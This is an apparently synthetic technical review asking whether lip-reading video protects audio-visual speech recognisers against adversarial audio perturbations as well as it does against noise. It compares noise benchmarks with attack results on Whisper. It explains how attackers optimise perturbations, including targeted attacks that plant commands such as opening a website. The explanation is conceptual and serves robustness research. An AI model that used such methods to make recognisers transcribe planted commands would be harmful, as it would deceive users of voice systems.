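# Whether lip reading's benefit for speech recognition in noise extends to adversarial audio

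## How speech recognisers use sound and lip movements

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into text. Most recognisers use only sound. Audio-visual speech recognition (AVSR) also uses video of the speaker's mouth, because background noise degrades the audio but not the video. In loud noise, AVSR models make far fewer errors than audio-only recognisers.

An attacker can make a speech recogniser write the wrong words by adding a small, computed change to the sound, often too faint for a listener to notice. The lips on the video still show what the speaker said. Whether the lip movements help the recogniser depends a good deal on how it combines sound and video.

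### From a clip to a transcript

LRS3, one of the field's two main benchmarks, holds more than 400 hours of English clips from 5,594 TED and TEDx talks (Afouras, Chung and Zisserman, *LRS3-TED*, 2018). In its format, a two-second clip of someone saying "bring the mat in from the porch" contains 50 video frames and 32,000 audio samples.

Lin and Harte (2024), in *Uncovering the Visual Contribution in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, describe how Auto-AVSR, an open-source model from 2023, handles such a clip. Its video input is a 96-by-96-pixel crop of the mouth from each frame, and its audio input is the raw waveform. Each stream goes into its own encoder, a neural network that turns the input into a sequence of feature vectors (lists of numbers, one for each short stretch of time). The audio encoder starts with one-dimensional convolutions, which are filters that slide along the waveform.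 The video encoder starts with a three-dimensional convolution that spans height, width and time, so its features reflect the lips' movement as well as their shape. A second stage in each encoder, a Conformer, mixes information across the whole utterance, so the features for the start of "mat" also depend on the sounds or mouth shapes around it.

Auto-AVSR processes sound and lip movements separately up to this point, then combines them by concatenation. For each moment, it joins the audio vector and the visual vector end to end, then uses a small network to reduce the result to the size of a visual vector. The decoder produces the transcript from this combined sequence, one piece of text at a time. It is a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. At each step, it uses the combined sequence and the text so far to compute a probability for every piece that could come next.

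Other models fuse the streams at different points. AV-HuBERT, introduced by Shi, Hsu and colleagues (2022) in *Learning Audio-Visual Speech Representation by Masked Multimodal Cluster Prediction*, fuses them early. It passes the sound through a single linear layer and the mouth video through a light image network, then concatenates the results and feeds them to a Transformer encoder, which does most of the processing. The model is first trained without transcripts, by hiding stretches of sound and video and having it predict which kind of speech unit belongs in the gap. To turn this encoder into a full AVSR model, Shi, Hsu and Mohamed (2022), in *Robust Self-Supervised Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, added a nine-layer decoder with cross-attention. At each step of the transcript, cross-attention computes a weight for every moment of the clip and gives the decoder the weighted average of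 the features, so the decoder can draw mostly on the end of the recording when it transcribes "porch".

Cross-attention can also fuse the sound and video itself. Of the six models that *Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) compared, Whisper-Flamingo keeps the two streams separate until the decoder. It adds extra cross-attention layers to Whisper, OpenAI's audio-only recogniser. These layers draw on the mouth video, and gates scale how much they contribute. Three of the other models, including Llama-AVSR, turn both streams into tokens for a large language model, which writes the transcript.

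In all of these designs, a fused decoder, which works from the audio and visual features together, produces the final text. None of them transcribes the lip movements separately and then checks the result against the sound. A change in the audio features can change every probability the decoder computes, and how much the visual features limit that change depends on the weights learned in training.

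### Counting errors

Word error rate (WER) is the usual score for a transcript. The scorer lines the transcript up with the words the speaker said and counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I. With N words actually spoken,

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

If the recogniser transcribes "bring the mat in from the porch" as "bring the bat from the front porch", it has substituted "bat" for "mat", deleted "in" and inserted "front". Three errors over seven spoken words give a WER of 43%.

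Insertions count as errors but do not add to N, so WER can exceed 100%. If the speaker says "stop here" and the transcript reads "please don't stop driving now", there are four errors over two spoken words, a WER of 200%. An attack that replaces a short utterance with a long sentence can easily push WER above 100%.

### What the lips leave out

Lip-only recognition, which transcribes speech from silent video of the mouth, is much harder than recognition from clean sound. In 2022, Shi and colleagues reported a word error rate of 26.9% for their best lip-only model on the LRS3 dataset, compared with 1.3% for an audio-only recogniser.

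Much of the gap comes from the anatomy of speech. *Visual speech discrimination and identification of natural and synthetic consonant stimuli* points out that only the lips, teeth, jaw and sometimes the tongue are directly visible. The larynx, which produces the voice, is hidden, and so is the velum, the flap that opens the passage to the nose. Razlighi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Read My Lips*, give the example of "pat", "bat" and "mat", which all begin with the lips closing and differ mainly in what happens in the throat and nose. Phoneticians call a group of sounds that look alike, such as "p", "b" and "m", a viseme. The sounds "f" and "v" form another.

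These look-alike words are better described as barely distinguishable than as identical. Bernstein and Liebenthal (2014), in *Neural pathways for visual speech perception*, review an experiment with pairs of spoken words that differed only in sounds from the same viseme, or from even more confusable sets. Participants had to pick the spoken word that matched a written one, so guessing would score about 50%. On the most confusable sets, hearing people with above-average lipreading skill scored 65 to 80%, and deaf participants 80 to 100%. The words can differ slightly on the face, for instance in how long the mouth stays open on a vowel before a final consonant. Machines also have trouble with these words. The lip-reading model in *Distinguishing Homophenes Using Multi-Head Visual-Audio Memory for Lip Reading* (2022) averaged 88.5% accuracy over its vocabulary but did worse on look-alike pairs.

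In a sentence about bringing something in from the porch, context rules out "pat" but not "bat" or "mat", so the recogniser needs sound to choose between them. Razlighi and colleagues observe that even weak sound may be enough. This suggests that lip movements help rule out some false transcripts more than others. Closed lips at the start of the word are evidence against "rat" but hardly any evidence against "bat", whatever has happened to the audio.

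### How large a change to the sound

Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the strength of the original speech with the strength of what someone or something has added to it. Noise experiments and attack experiments both use it, which allows a comparison between them. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) gives the formula for an attack as

SNR = 20 log₁₀ (‖x‖ / ‖δ‖) decibels,

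where x is the original recording, δ (delta) is the addition, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared samples, a measure of overall amplitude. Energy goes with the square of amplitude. A higher SNR means a smaller addition.

| SNR | Amplitude of the addition, relative to the speech | Energy of the addition, relative to the speech |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | equal | equal |
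| 20 dB | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| 40 dB | 1/100 | 1/10,000 |

Below 0 dB the addition is stronger than the speech; at −10 dB it has ten times the energy.

The experiments with noise and those with attacks used very different signal-to-noise ratios. Shi and colleagues tested AV-HuBERT with noise at five levels from −10 to 10 dB. At 0 dB, with a babble of many mixed voices, the video cut its WER from 15.7% to 5.8%. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), which reports attacks on Whisper, counted a targeted attack as a success only above 30 dB. Its untargeted attacks at 40 dB raised the WER of Whisper models by 35 to 89 percentage points, using perturbations with one ten-thousandth of the energy that noise has at 0 dB.

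Listeners would typically struggle to hear a sound added to a clip when the signal-to-noise ratio is above 20 to 25 dB, according to *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021). This is a rule of thumb, because the ratio is calculated over the whole clip and a faint hiss is easier to hear in a pause than under a loud vowel.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by optimization, that makes a model err. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, put it formally. Let f be the recogniser and x the recording. The attacker looks for a δ such that

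f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε (epsilon) is the size limit. To find one, the attacker uses the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives a particular transcript a low probability. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong output, so the attacker raises the loss on the correct words. A targeted attack seeks an output that the attacker has chosen, say "leave the door unlocked tonight", so the attacker lowers the loss on that sentence.

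The two goals need different scores. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) measures an untargeted attack by the WER against the true words, where higher means a stronger attack, and a targeted attack by the WER against the chosen sentence, where lower means stronger. A perturbation that turns "bring the mat in from the porch" into gibberish fails as a targeted attack but still ruins the transcript. If lip reading blocked chosen sentences but let gibberish through, it would help a user who fears planted commands but not one who needs captions.

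Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients, which show whether slightly raising or lowering the value of each sound sample would increase or decrease the loss. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box attacks test a defence more severely because the attacker can tailor the perturbation to the exact model.

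An attacker can tamper with the audio or the video that an AVSR model receives. An audio-only attack alters just the audio, though the model still receives both inputs. The lip movements in the video therefore remain reliable evidence of what the speaker said. However, a white-box attacker also has the video and can take it into account when computing gradients with respect to the audio.

### What it would mean for the benefit to extend

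Take an AVSR model with sound and mouth video as its inputs, and an attacker who optimizes a perturbation of the sound within a size limit and leaves the video alone. Does the video still reduce the damage, as it does in noise? The benefit could extend to attacked audio in three senses:

- Fewer errors: at the same perturbation size, the attacked AVSR model makes fewer errors than a matched audio-only recogniser under attack.
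- A costlier attack: to do the same damage, or to obtain the same chosen sentence, the attacker needs a larger perturbation against the AVSR model than against the audio-only recogniser.
- No worse than the lips: the attacked AVSR model does at least as well as its lips alone would, with no sound at all.

The two recognisers are "matched" if one uses video, the other doesn't, and they differ as little as possible otherwise. Shi and colleagues came close to matching in their noise experiments by fine-tuning the same pre-trained network twice on the same labelled speech, once with the visual features and once with zeros in their place. If the recognisers aren't matched, a difference in how well they withstand an attack could come from the training data or the size of the network.

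Lin and Harte measure the benefit of lip movements in noise as an "effective SNR gain", which is how much more noise the audio-visual recogniser can take before its WER rises to that of the audio-only recogniser at 0 dB. The same measure can be applied to attacks. If an attacker could defeat the audio-only recogniser at an SNR of 40 dB but needed 34 dB against the AVSR model, the gain would be 6 dB, and the attacker would have had to double the amplitude of the perturbation. Even with a gain like that, the perturbation may still be too quiet to notice.

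An AVSR model can do better than an audio-only recogniser but worse than lip-only recognition, or the reverse. In an example with invented figures, an attack raises the audio-only recogniser's WER to 95% and the AVSR model's to 70%, while lip-only recognition of the same clips has a WER of 27%. Adding video has reduced the errors, but ignoring the sound would have reduced them much further. Under a very weak attack, the AVSR model might have a WER of 10% and the audio-only recogniser 8%, both well below the lip-only WER.

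The lip-only figure also depends on which model reads the lips. When Cappellazzo and colleagues removed the audio from their six models, the four that had trained only on the combined task failed almost completely. AV-HuBERT and Omni-AVSR, whose training had included lip-only recognition, did better. If a model cannot read lips without audio, even a badly damaged transcript may beat its lip-only score. A separate model trained for lip reading gives a more useful baseline because it measures how much of the speech can be recognised from the video.

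In all three senses, the attacker must optimize the perturbation afresh against the model under test. Perturbations designed for one model may also work on another, as *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) notes, but they don't always. If a perturbation computed for an audio-only recogniser fails on an AVSR model, the lip movements may have helped, or the perturbation may only have been fitted to a different network. An attacker with white-box access to the AVSR model would compute a new perturbation through its audio encoder, fusion and decoder, taking the speaker's real lip movements into account.

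## What lip reading adds when the sound is noisy

Video of the mouth helps a speech recogniser most when the sound is noisiest. It removes very few errors in clean speech but can remove more than half in loud babble. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers add recorded noise to a clip's audio at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio and leave the video unchanged.

### The benefit in babble

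In a landmark 2022 experiment, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the Large version of AV-HuBERT with and without video, using 433 hours of transcribed speech from LRS3. For both recognisers, each clip had a one-in-four chance of having noise mixed in at 0 dB, in pre-training and again in fine-tuning. The researchers made the test babble by mixing 30 clips from LRS3, whereas the training babble came from MUSAN, a public collection of music, speech and noise recordings.

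| SNR | Audio-only WER (%) | Audio-visual WER (%) | Gain (percentage points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 97.5 | 34.9 | 62.6 | 64% |
| −5 dB | 62.3 | 16.6 | 45.7 | 73% |
| 0 dB | 15.7 | 5.8 | 9.9 | 63% |
| 5 dB | 5.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 49% |
| 10 dB | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 23% |
| Clean | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 13% |

The gain from lip reading shrinks from over 60 points in noise to 0.2 in clean speech, partly because a recogniser that makes few errors leaves few to remove. But the share of errors removed also shrinks, from about two thirds at 0 dB and below to an eighth in clean speech. The LRS3 test set lasts less than an hour, so at three words a second, a gain of 0.2 points is around 20 words.

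In this table, the audio-only recogniser makes many errors only where the noise is loud. An attack causes many errors with an added sound at 35 to 40 dB, far fainter than any noise tested here. The figures for light noise don't show that lip movements would fail against an attack, because there were almost no errors for them to correct.

The benefit can also be expressed in decibels. AV-HuBERT has about the same WER with video at −5 dB as without it at 0 dB. Interpolating between the rows gives an effective SNR gain of roughly 4.6 dB, so with video the recogniser tolerates nearly three times as much noise energy. Lin and Harte measured effective SNR gains of 2.3 to 6.1 dB for three other systems in pink noise, a steady hiss that is stronger at low frequencies. They cite a 2001 study that found a gain of about 6 dB for both people and machines, though in lighter noise.

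In Lin and Harte's test, the recogniser Auto-AVSR had the lowest WER at every noise level, but its gain from lip reading was only 3.7 dB on LRS2, a dataset of BBC television clips, and 2.5 dB on LRS3. AVEC made the most errors in noise but gained more from lip reading, 6.1 dB on LRS2 and 4.4 dB on LRS3. Auto-AVSR had trained on more than four times as much data as AVEC, and much of its robustness evidently came from better audio recognition. A low audio-visual WER in noise is therefore weak evidence of good lip reading unless an audio-only result is reported with it.

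### Hidden sounds and competing voices

Lip movements help the recogniser in noise by supplying information about speech sounds that the noise has covered and by showing which voice to transcribe.

Music and environmental noise mostly test the first of these. When Shi and colleagues added such noise at −10 dB, the audio-only recogniser had a word error rate of 38.7% and the audio-visual one 9.7%. Lip-only versions of AV-HuBERT get about 27 to 29% on the same test set, so combining sound and lips worked much better than using either alone. We would expect this if sound and lip movements carry different information, with even faint sound helping to separate words that look alike.

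Lin and Harte tested how much the recognisers depended on the mouth by painting over the lips for the first third of each word. In pink noise at 0 dB, this raised Auto-AVSR's WER on LRS2 from 3.5% to 6.1% and AVEC's from 15.6% to 24.6%. Hiding the lips for the middle third instead raised WER by about as much for Auto-AVSR and slightly more for AVEC. The painted frames may have disrupted the models' processing as well as removing information, so the test probably overstates how much seeing the lips helps.

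A second speaker causes a different kind of error. At 10 dB the competing voice has a tenth of the energy of the main one and can hide little of it. Yet Shi and colleagues' audio-only recogniser had a WER of 8.3% in this condition, against 2.6% in babble at the same level, and at 0 dB it had 37.3%, against 15.7% in babble. The words are still audible, but when the two voices are equally loud, nothing in the audio reliably indicates which one to transcribe. The lips move in time with only one of them, and with video the WER at 0 dB fell to 2.9%, close to the score in clean speech.

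Adding video cut the average word error rate from 48.1% to 7.7% in overlapping speech and from 25.8% to 9.6% in other kinds of noise. These averages cover five noise levels and three ways of pre-training the model. The version pre-trained with noise had lower error rates in overlapping speech, 40.5% without video and 4.6% with it. Shi and colleagues conclude that the video works as a form of source separation, the task of isolating one voice from a mixture.

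Babble presents two problems at once, because it covers the target speech and is itself speech. *Adapting Speech Foundation Models for Unified Multimodal Speech Recognition* (2025) compared several audio-only and audio-visual models on LRS3 and found babble the hardest of four noise types, particularly below 0 dB. The audio-only models degraded much faster than the audio-visual ones.

### What noisy training contributes

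A model that receives video does not automatically make good use of the lips. Shi and colleagues point out that sound is the easier input to learn from, so a recogniser trained only on clean speech may rely on it too heavily and fail to use the lips when the sound deteriorates. They tested this on the smaller Base version of AV-HuBERT, fine-tuned on 30 hours of transcribed speech, by adding noise in pre-training, fine-tuning, both or neither. The figures are averages over four types of noise and five noise levels.

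| Pre-training audio | Fine-tuning audio | Audio-only WER (%) | Audio-visual WER (%) | Share of errors removed by video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 46.3 | 28.2 | 39% |
| Noisy | Clean | 33.8 | 12.5 | 63% |
| Clean | Noisy | 37.3 | 13.1 | 65% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 33.3 | 10.3 | 69% |

Video helped even when the model had not been trained with noise, so part of the benefit does not depend on such training. But adding noise during training made video far more useful. It lowered the audio-only WER by 13 points and the audio-visual WER by almost 18, even though the audio-visual recogniser made fewer errors to begin with. Adding noise in either training stage alone produced most of the improvement.

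Jain, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the same idea in *Candor-LR*, training AV-HuBERT on LRS2 and LRS3 together and testing it in babble at −10 dB. With clean training, the audio-visual WER on LRS3 was 78.6%. Mixing babble into a quarter of the training clips lowered it to 30.8%. They interpret this as the model learning to rely on the lips. That is plausible, but WER can't separate better use of the lips from better recognition of noisy audio. Separating them requires other methods that measure each stream's contribution.

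Noisy training can also increase errors. Jain and colleagues took a model trained only on LRS3 and tested it on recorded video calls with babble at 10 dB. Its WER was 39.0% after clean training and 69.5% after noisy training. They suggest that the model had overfitted to a narrow combination of speech and synthetic noise. Training on more varied speech removed the increase. So the benefit depends on how well the training conditions match the test conditions, and none of these models was trained on optimized perturbations.

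### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Newer recognisers start from components that already cope well with noise, such as Whisper's audio encoder, and often use a large language model to write the transcript. Video still makes a large difference to some of them. *Attention-Guided Reliability Scaling for Contrastive Decoding in Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Kim, Yang and Chang, 2026) tests three such systems (Llama-AVSR, Omni-AVSR and Qwen-AVSR) with and without video, against a mixture of noise, speech and music from MUSAN. At −10 dB, Llama-AVSR had a WER of 75.7% from sound alone and 23.6% with video.

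The audio-only figures in this test come from the same trained model with the video tokens left out. Removing the video could itself cause errors, which would exaggerate the benefit of lip reading. In clean speech, removing it barely changed Llama-AVSR's WER, which was 0.95% with video and 1.0% without. The comparison therefore looks reasonable, though the removal itself might cause more errors in noise.

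*Robust LLM-based Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with Sparse Modality Alignment* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AVUR-LLM, the system with the lowest audio-visual error rates in babble. It combines Whisper, AV-HuBERT's visual encoder and a language model. The system produces several candidate transcripts from the sound and video, and the language model then scores each one by how well it fits a compressed code for the lip movements and how well it reads as English. On LRS3 with MUSAN babble, the word error rate was 1.7% at 0 dB and 12.9% at −10 dB. Without the scoring step, the 0 dB rate rose to 5.5%. Some of that improvement may come from the language model's knowledge of English, and the paper gives no audio-only results in noise, so the share due to the lips is unknown.

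Jain and colleagues provide the best recent evidence from ordinary conversation. Their dataset, Candor-LR, consists of clips from unscripted two-person video calls and includes a 60-hour test set. For the results below, they trained AV-HuBERT on LRS2, LRS3 and Candor-LR, with babble added to some clips.

| System | Source | Test speech and noise | 0 dB: audio-only WER (%) | 0 dB: with video (%) | −10 dB: audio-only WER (%) | −10 dB: with video (%) |
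|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | Kim and colleagues | LRS3, MUSAN mixture | 6.6 | 3.7 | 75.7 | 23.6 |
| Omni-AVSR | Kim and colleagues | LRS3, MUSAN mixture | 9.4 | 5.0 | 80.3 | 25.1 |
| Qwen-AVSR | Kim and colleagues | LRS3, MUSAN mixture | 10.3 | 6.0 | 80.5 | 27.2 |
| AVUR-LLM | Su and colleagues | LRS3, MUSAN babble | – | 1.7 | – | 12.9 |
| AV-HuBERT | Jain and colleagues | Candor-LR, babble | 77.5 | 27.6 | 123.5 | 82.0 |

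On the video calls, adding lip video cut the WER by about 50 points at 0 dB, five times the gain that Shi and colleagues found on LRS3 at that level. Even with no added noise, it cut the WER from 13.9% to 8.5%. The calls are harder to recognise from sound alone, which leaves more errors for the video to correct.

The rows of this table are not a ranking, because the speech and noise differ between them. *M2S-AVSR* (2026) cautions that noisy results may not be strictly comparable between papers, as researchers generate babble in different ways. *Whisper-Flamingo* (2024) reports that a fine-tuned audio-only Whisper model at −5 dB had a WER of 73.5% in babble made from LRS3 voices, 94.1% in MUSAN babble and 68.2% in MuAViC babble. The choice of babble alone changed the WER by up to 26 points. Su and colleagues compared AVUR-LLM, tested in MUSAN babble, with AV-HuBERT figures that match Shi and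 colleagues' results in LRS3 babble.

The benefit also varies by model, even within a single type of babble. In LRS3 babble at 0 dB, the fine-tuned Whisper model and AV-HuBERT had almost the same WER from audio alone, 15.5% and 15.7%. Adding video lowered the WER to 5.8% for AV-HuBERT but only to 12.9% for Whisper-Flamingo, the version of Whisper that uses video. Other configurations of Whisper-Flamingo reached 5.6 to 6.3% in babble at 0 dB, so the weak result doesn't apply to every configuration.

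*mWhisper-Flamingo for Multilingual Audio-Visual Noise-Robust Speech Recognition* (2025), which extends Whisper-Flamingo to more languages, also reports a modest gain. In babble at 0 dB, adding video to the sound lowered the average word error rate for languages other than English from 48.0% to 43.7% with the medium-sized model and from 55.3% to 50.4% with the small one. These are reductions of about a tenth, compared with nearly two thirds for AV-HuBERT on English.

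Kim and colleagues' main experiment suggests that even a strong system does not use all the information in lip movements. At each step of the transcript, they computed the probability of every possible next piece of text twice, once with the video and once without it. They boosted the pieces that the video made more likely, adjusting the boost according to signs of how reliable the sound was. This needed no further training and reduced Llama-AVSR's WER on LRS3 in heavy noise (−10 dB) from 23.6% to 21.7%. A fixed, stronger boost brought it down to 20.3% but raised the WER on clean speech from 0.95% to 1.14%.

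### Fused models and lip reading alone

One of the three senses in which the benefit could extend to attacked audio was that a model using both sound and lip movements should do no worse than one using lip movements alone. Several models fail this test even in ordinary noise when it is loud enough. In babble at −10 dB, Shi and colleagues' AV-HuBERT had a word error rate of 34.9%, while lip-only versions of the model score under 30%.

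In heavy noise, an audio-visual model trained on clean speech can do much worse than lip reading alone. On LRS3 at −10 dB, Jain and colleagues' clean-trained model had a word error rate (WER) of 78.6%, against 28.3% for lip-only recognition with the same training data. The video was intact, but the damaged sound in the fused features prevented the model from using most of the visual information. Training on noisy speech almost closed the gap, lowering the WER to 30.8%. On the video calls, the noise-trained model had a WER of 57.9% at −5 dB and 82.0% at −10 dB, against 69.5% for lip-only recognition.

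The noise level at which lip reading alone beats the fused model depends on the type of noise. Buitrago, Gálvez and Hernando (2026), in *Improving Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Synthetic Visual Data Augmentation*, trained AV-HuBERT on Spanish, using computer-generated lip movements for most of the video. In babble, lip-only recognition became slightly better below about −3 dB. In technical and environmental noise, which resembles speech less, that happened only at about −18 dB. Video also helped this model much less than it helped the English ones, cutting the WER in babble by a relative 5 to 10%. Its lip reading was poor, with a WER between 67% and 98% depending on the test set, so the fused model had less to gain from it.

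AVUR-LLM is an exception among these systems. Its word error rate at −10 dB is 12.9%, well below the 19.1% of Auto-AVSR's lip-only model, the best lip-only result on LRS3 in these comparisons. A fused model can therefore recognize speech more accurately from badly damaged sound and clear lips than from the lips alone. But models often fail to do so in loud noise, even though the noise is random and not designed to mislead the decoder.

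### Speech without added noise

Without added noise, the benefit of video is small on LRS3 and often disappears on other recordings. In *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers*, Lin, Petridis and colleagues (2026) built a new test set to match LRS3 in seven respects, including speaker age, head angle and clip length. Five leading models with WERs of 1.5% or less on LRS3 had WERs between 14.0% and 23.5% on the new set. Adding video slightly raised the WER of three of the five, Llama-AVSR (15.3% to 16.5%), Whisper-Flamingo (16.6% to 18.6%) and USR (21.0% to 21.5%). It lowered Auto-AVSR's WER from 16.4% to 14.0%, but that model had trained on material from the same pool of videos.

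These differences are small. The reference transcripts came from Whisper and had an error rate of 2.3% in the hour that the researchers checked by hand. Whisper-Flamingo and Llama-AVSR both use Whisper's encoder, so the transcripts may slightly favour their audio-only results.

Video raises error rates more on other recordings. In *AVSRBench*, Jain and Harte (2026) ran three models on six datasets, again with no added noise. On GRID, where speakers read fixed six-word commands such as "place blue in b 7 please", adding video raised Auto-AVSR's WER from 12.6% to 21.5% and Llama-AVSR's from 42.3% to 84.1%. The main exception outside LRS2 and LRS3 was a set of similar commands from people who heard loud noise through headphones as they spoke. People exaggerate their mouth movements in noise, and here video reduced Auto-AVSR's WER from 14.0% to 11.7%. Jain and Harte conclude that current models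 use visual features regardless of their quality, so unfamiliar video can introduce errors into a transcript that would have been correct from the sound alone.

In loud noise, video may help enough to outweigh this problem. Kim and colleagues found that at −10 dB, video cut Llama-AVSR's WER on LRS2 from 85.8% to 36.1%, even though the model had not been trained on that dataset. More suitable training also helps. When Jain and colleagues trained AV-HuBERT on video calls as well as LRS2 and LRS3, the benefit of seeing the lips on such calls, with no added noise, rose from 1.4 to 6.5 points. But an attack usually starts from a clean recording, where a fused model may already be a point or two worse than the audio-only one on unfamiliar speakers.

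## How an optimized audio perturbation differs from noise

Noise tests measure average-case robustness, meaning how well a recogniser copes with a typical disturbance. The hiss or babble comes from a random-number generator or a recording and does not depend on the recogniser under test. An attacker searches for the most harmful disturbance of a given size, usually for one particular recogniser and clip, so an attack tests worst-case robustness.

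White noise as strong as the speech causes about as many errors in the largest Whisper model as an optimized perturbation does with one ten-thousandth of the energy.

### What the attacker optimizes

The attacker works with the model's loss on a transcript. For a recogniser that writes text one piece at a time, the usual loss is

L(f(x), y) = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(y_T)],

where p(y_t) is the probability that the recogniser f gives to piece t of the transcript y, given the recording x and the earlier pieces. If "mat" has a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.1 to the loss. If its probability falls to 0.01, it adds 4.6.

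In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to

maximize L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the true transcript, δ the perturbation and ε the size limit. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a false transcript y′ and tries to

minimize L(f(x + δ), y′) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For an AVSR model, f has the video as a further input, which an audio-only attack leaves fixed.

The attacker optimizes the loss because word error rate (WER) is hard to optimize directly. WER counts whole words, and a tiny change to one audio sample usually doesn't change any word in the transcript. The loss does change, so it has a useful gradient.

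The standard method for an untargeted attack is gradient ascent with projection. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss and shifts every audio sample slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If the perturbation then exceeds the size limit, the attacker projects it, which means replacing it with the nearest perturbation within the limit. The attacker repeats these steps, recomputing the gradient each time because the direction that raises the loss fastest changes as the audio changes. In a targeted attack, the samples move in the direction that lowers the loss on the attacker's chosen sentence.

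A targeted attack is much harder than an untargeted one, because it succeeds only if every piece of the chosen sentence beats its competitors.

### A linear example

A simple model shows why optimization makes such a difference. One second of audio contains 16,000 samples. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of them,

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆₀₀₀x₁₆₀₀₀,

and outputs "mat" if S is positive and "rat" if it is negative. Every weight is either +1 or −1. Now change each sample by the same small amount a, up or down. The energy of the change is 16,000a², whatever the signs.

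If the signs are random, most contributions to S cancel. The typical (root-mean-square) change in S is √16,000 × a, or about 126a. An attacker who knows the weights can instead lower every sample with a weight of +1 and raise every sample with a weight of −1. Every contribution then lowers S, for a total drop of 16,000a, about 126 times the typical random change.

Random noise would need 126 times the amplitude of an aligned perturbation to move the score as far. The attacker's advantage is therefore 20 log₁₀ 126, or 42 dB, so noise at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB typically moves the score about as far as an aligned perturbation at an SNR of 42 dB.

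*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because the effects of many tiny input changes can add up. The total effect grows with the number of input values. A linear model responds most to the signal that best matches its weights, even if other signals are much louder.

To include lip reading in the example, suppose the video adds a fixed positive amount to S, because closed lips favour "mat" over "rat". The noise and the attack must then both grow by the same factor to overcome the larger score. If lip movements gave a 4.6 dB benefit in noise, roughly AV-HuBERT's effective gain in babble, they would give the same benefit against the attack. The attack would then have to be at about 37 dB instead of 42 dB, which is still very faint. If the attacker aimed for "bat" instead of "rat", the lips would add almost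 nothing. This is only a toy model, but it shows how a real benefit from lip reading could still be too small to stop an attack.

### Why real networks only roughly follow it

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to non-linear models. A model's answer changes at its decision boundary. If that boundary curves only slightly, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest successful perturbation to change the answer, where d is the number of inputs. In the example above, √d is 126.

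Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can use only m randomly chosen directions out of d. This attacker needs a perturbation √(d/m) times the smallest size, which is only ten times larger when 1% of the directions are available. For one second of audio, that would mean 160 directions, and the perturbation would still be 22 dB smaller than the random noise needed for the same effect. On four pairings of image network and dataset, the average measured sizes were within 10% of the formula's predictions, even with 1% of the directions. They did not test speech recognisers.

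Real networks are also far from linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significant non-linear behaviour even within a small perturbation, and more of it along the direction of a simple attack than along random directions. This contradicts the 2014 explanation's assumption of linearity, but the gap between noise and attack can exist without linearity. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes decision boundaries that curve sharply in some directions, are flat in others, and are usually far from the data in random directions.

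Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reviews explanations based on linearity, the high dimension of the inputs and the shape of the data, and proposes its own.

For speech, the figure of 42 dB depends on how many samples affect a decision. The linear example gives 39 dB if half a second of audio determines a word, and 52 dB if ten seconds do. The example also treats noise as random signs, which real background noise is not. Babble contains speech sounds, so it probably matches what a recogniser responds to better than hiss does, which would narrow the gap.

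### Whisper in white noise and under attack

Olivier and Raj compared optimized perturbations with noise on speech recognisers in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, first released in 2022 and revised in 2023. They took 75 utterances from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and attacked each Whisper model with full access to its parameters. They also attacked a SpeechBrain recogniser trained only on LibriSpeech. For the targeted attack, which takes much longer to compute, they used 17 utterances and one fixed target sentence, a command to open a website.

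| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean WER (%) | White noise, 0 dB: WER (%) | Untargeted attack, 40 dB: WER (%) | Untargeted attack, 35 dB: WER (%) | Targeted attack: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 | 2.4 | 89.1 | 63.2 | 75.9 | 100 |
| Whisper small, English-only | 244 | 1.9 | 46.1 | 53.9 | 67.2 | 82.4 |
| Whisper tiny, multilingual | 39 | 5.8 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 103 | 82.3 |
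| Whisper base, multilingual | 74 | 3.4 | 77.9 | 80.4 | 90.3 | 76.5 |
| Whisper small, multilingual | 244 | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 75.4 | 52.9 |
| Whisper medium, multilingual | 769 | 1.5 | 36.5 | 38.9 | 49.5 | 64.7 |
| Whisper large, multilingual | 1,550 | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 45.3 | 82.4 |

Whisper large had a WER of 1.6% on the clean recordings, 32.6% in white noise at 0 dB and 34.1% under an optimized perturbation at 40 dB. The other multilingual models also made slightly more errors under the 40 dB attack than in the noise. For all these models, white noise had to be at least 40 dB louder than the optimized perturbation to cause as many errors. This is close to the 42 dB in the linear example, but partly by luck, because most utterances last longer than a second and WER doesn't rise in proportion to a score. For SpeechBrain, the difference was less than 40 dB.

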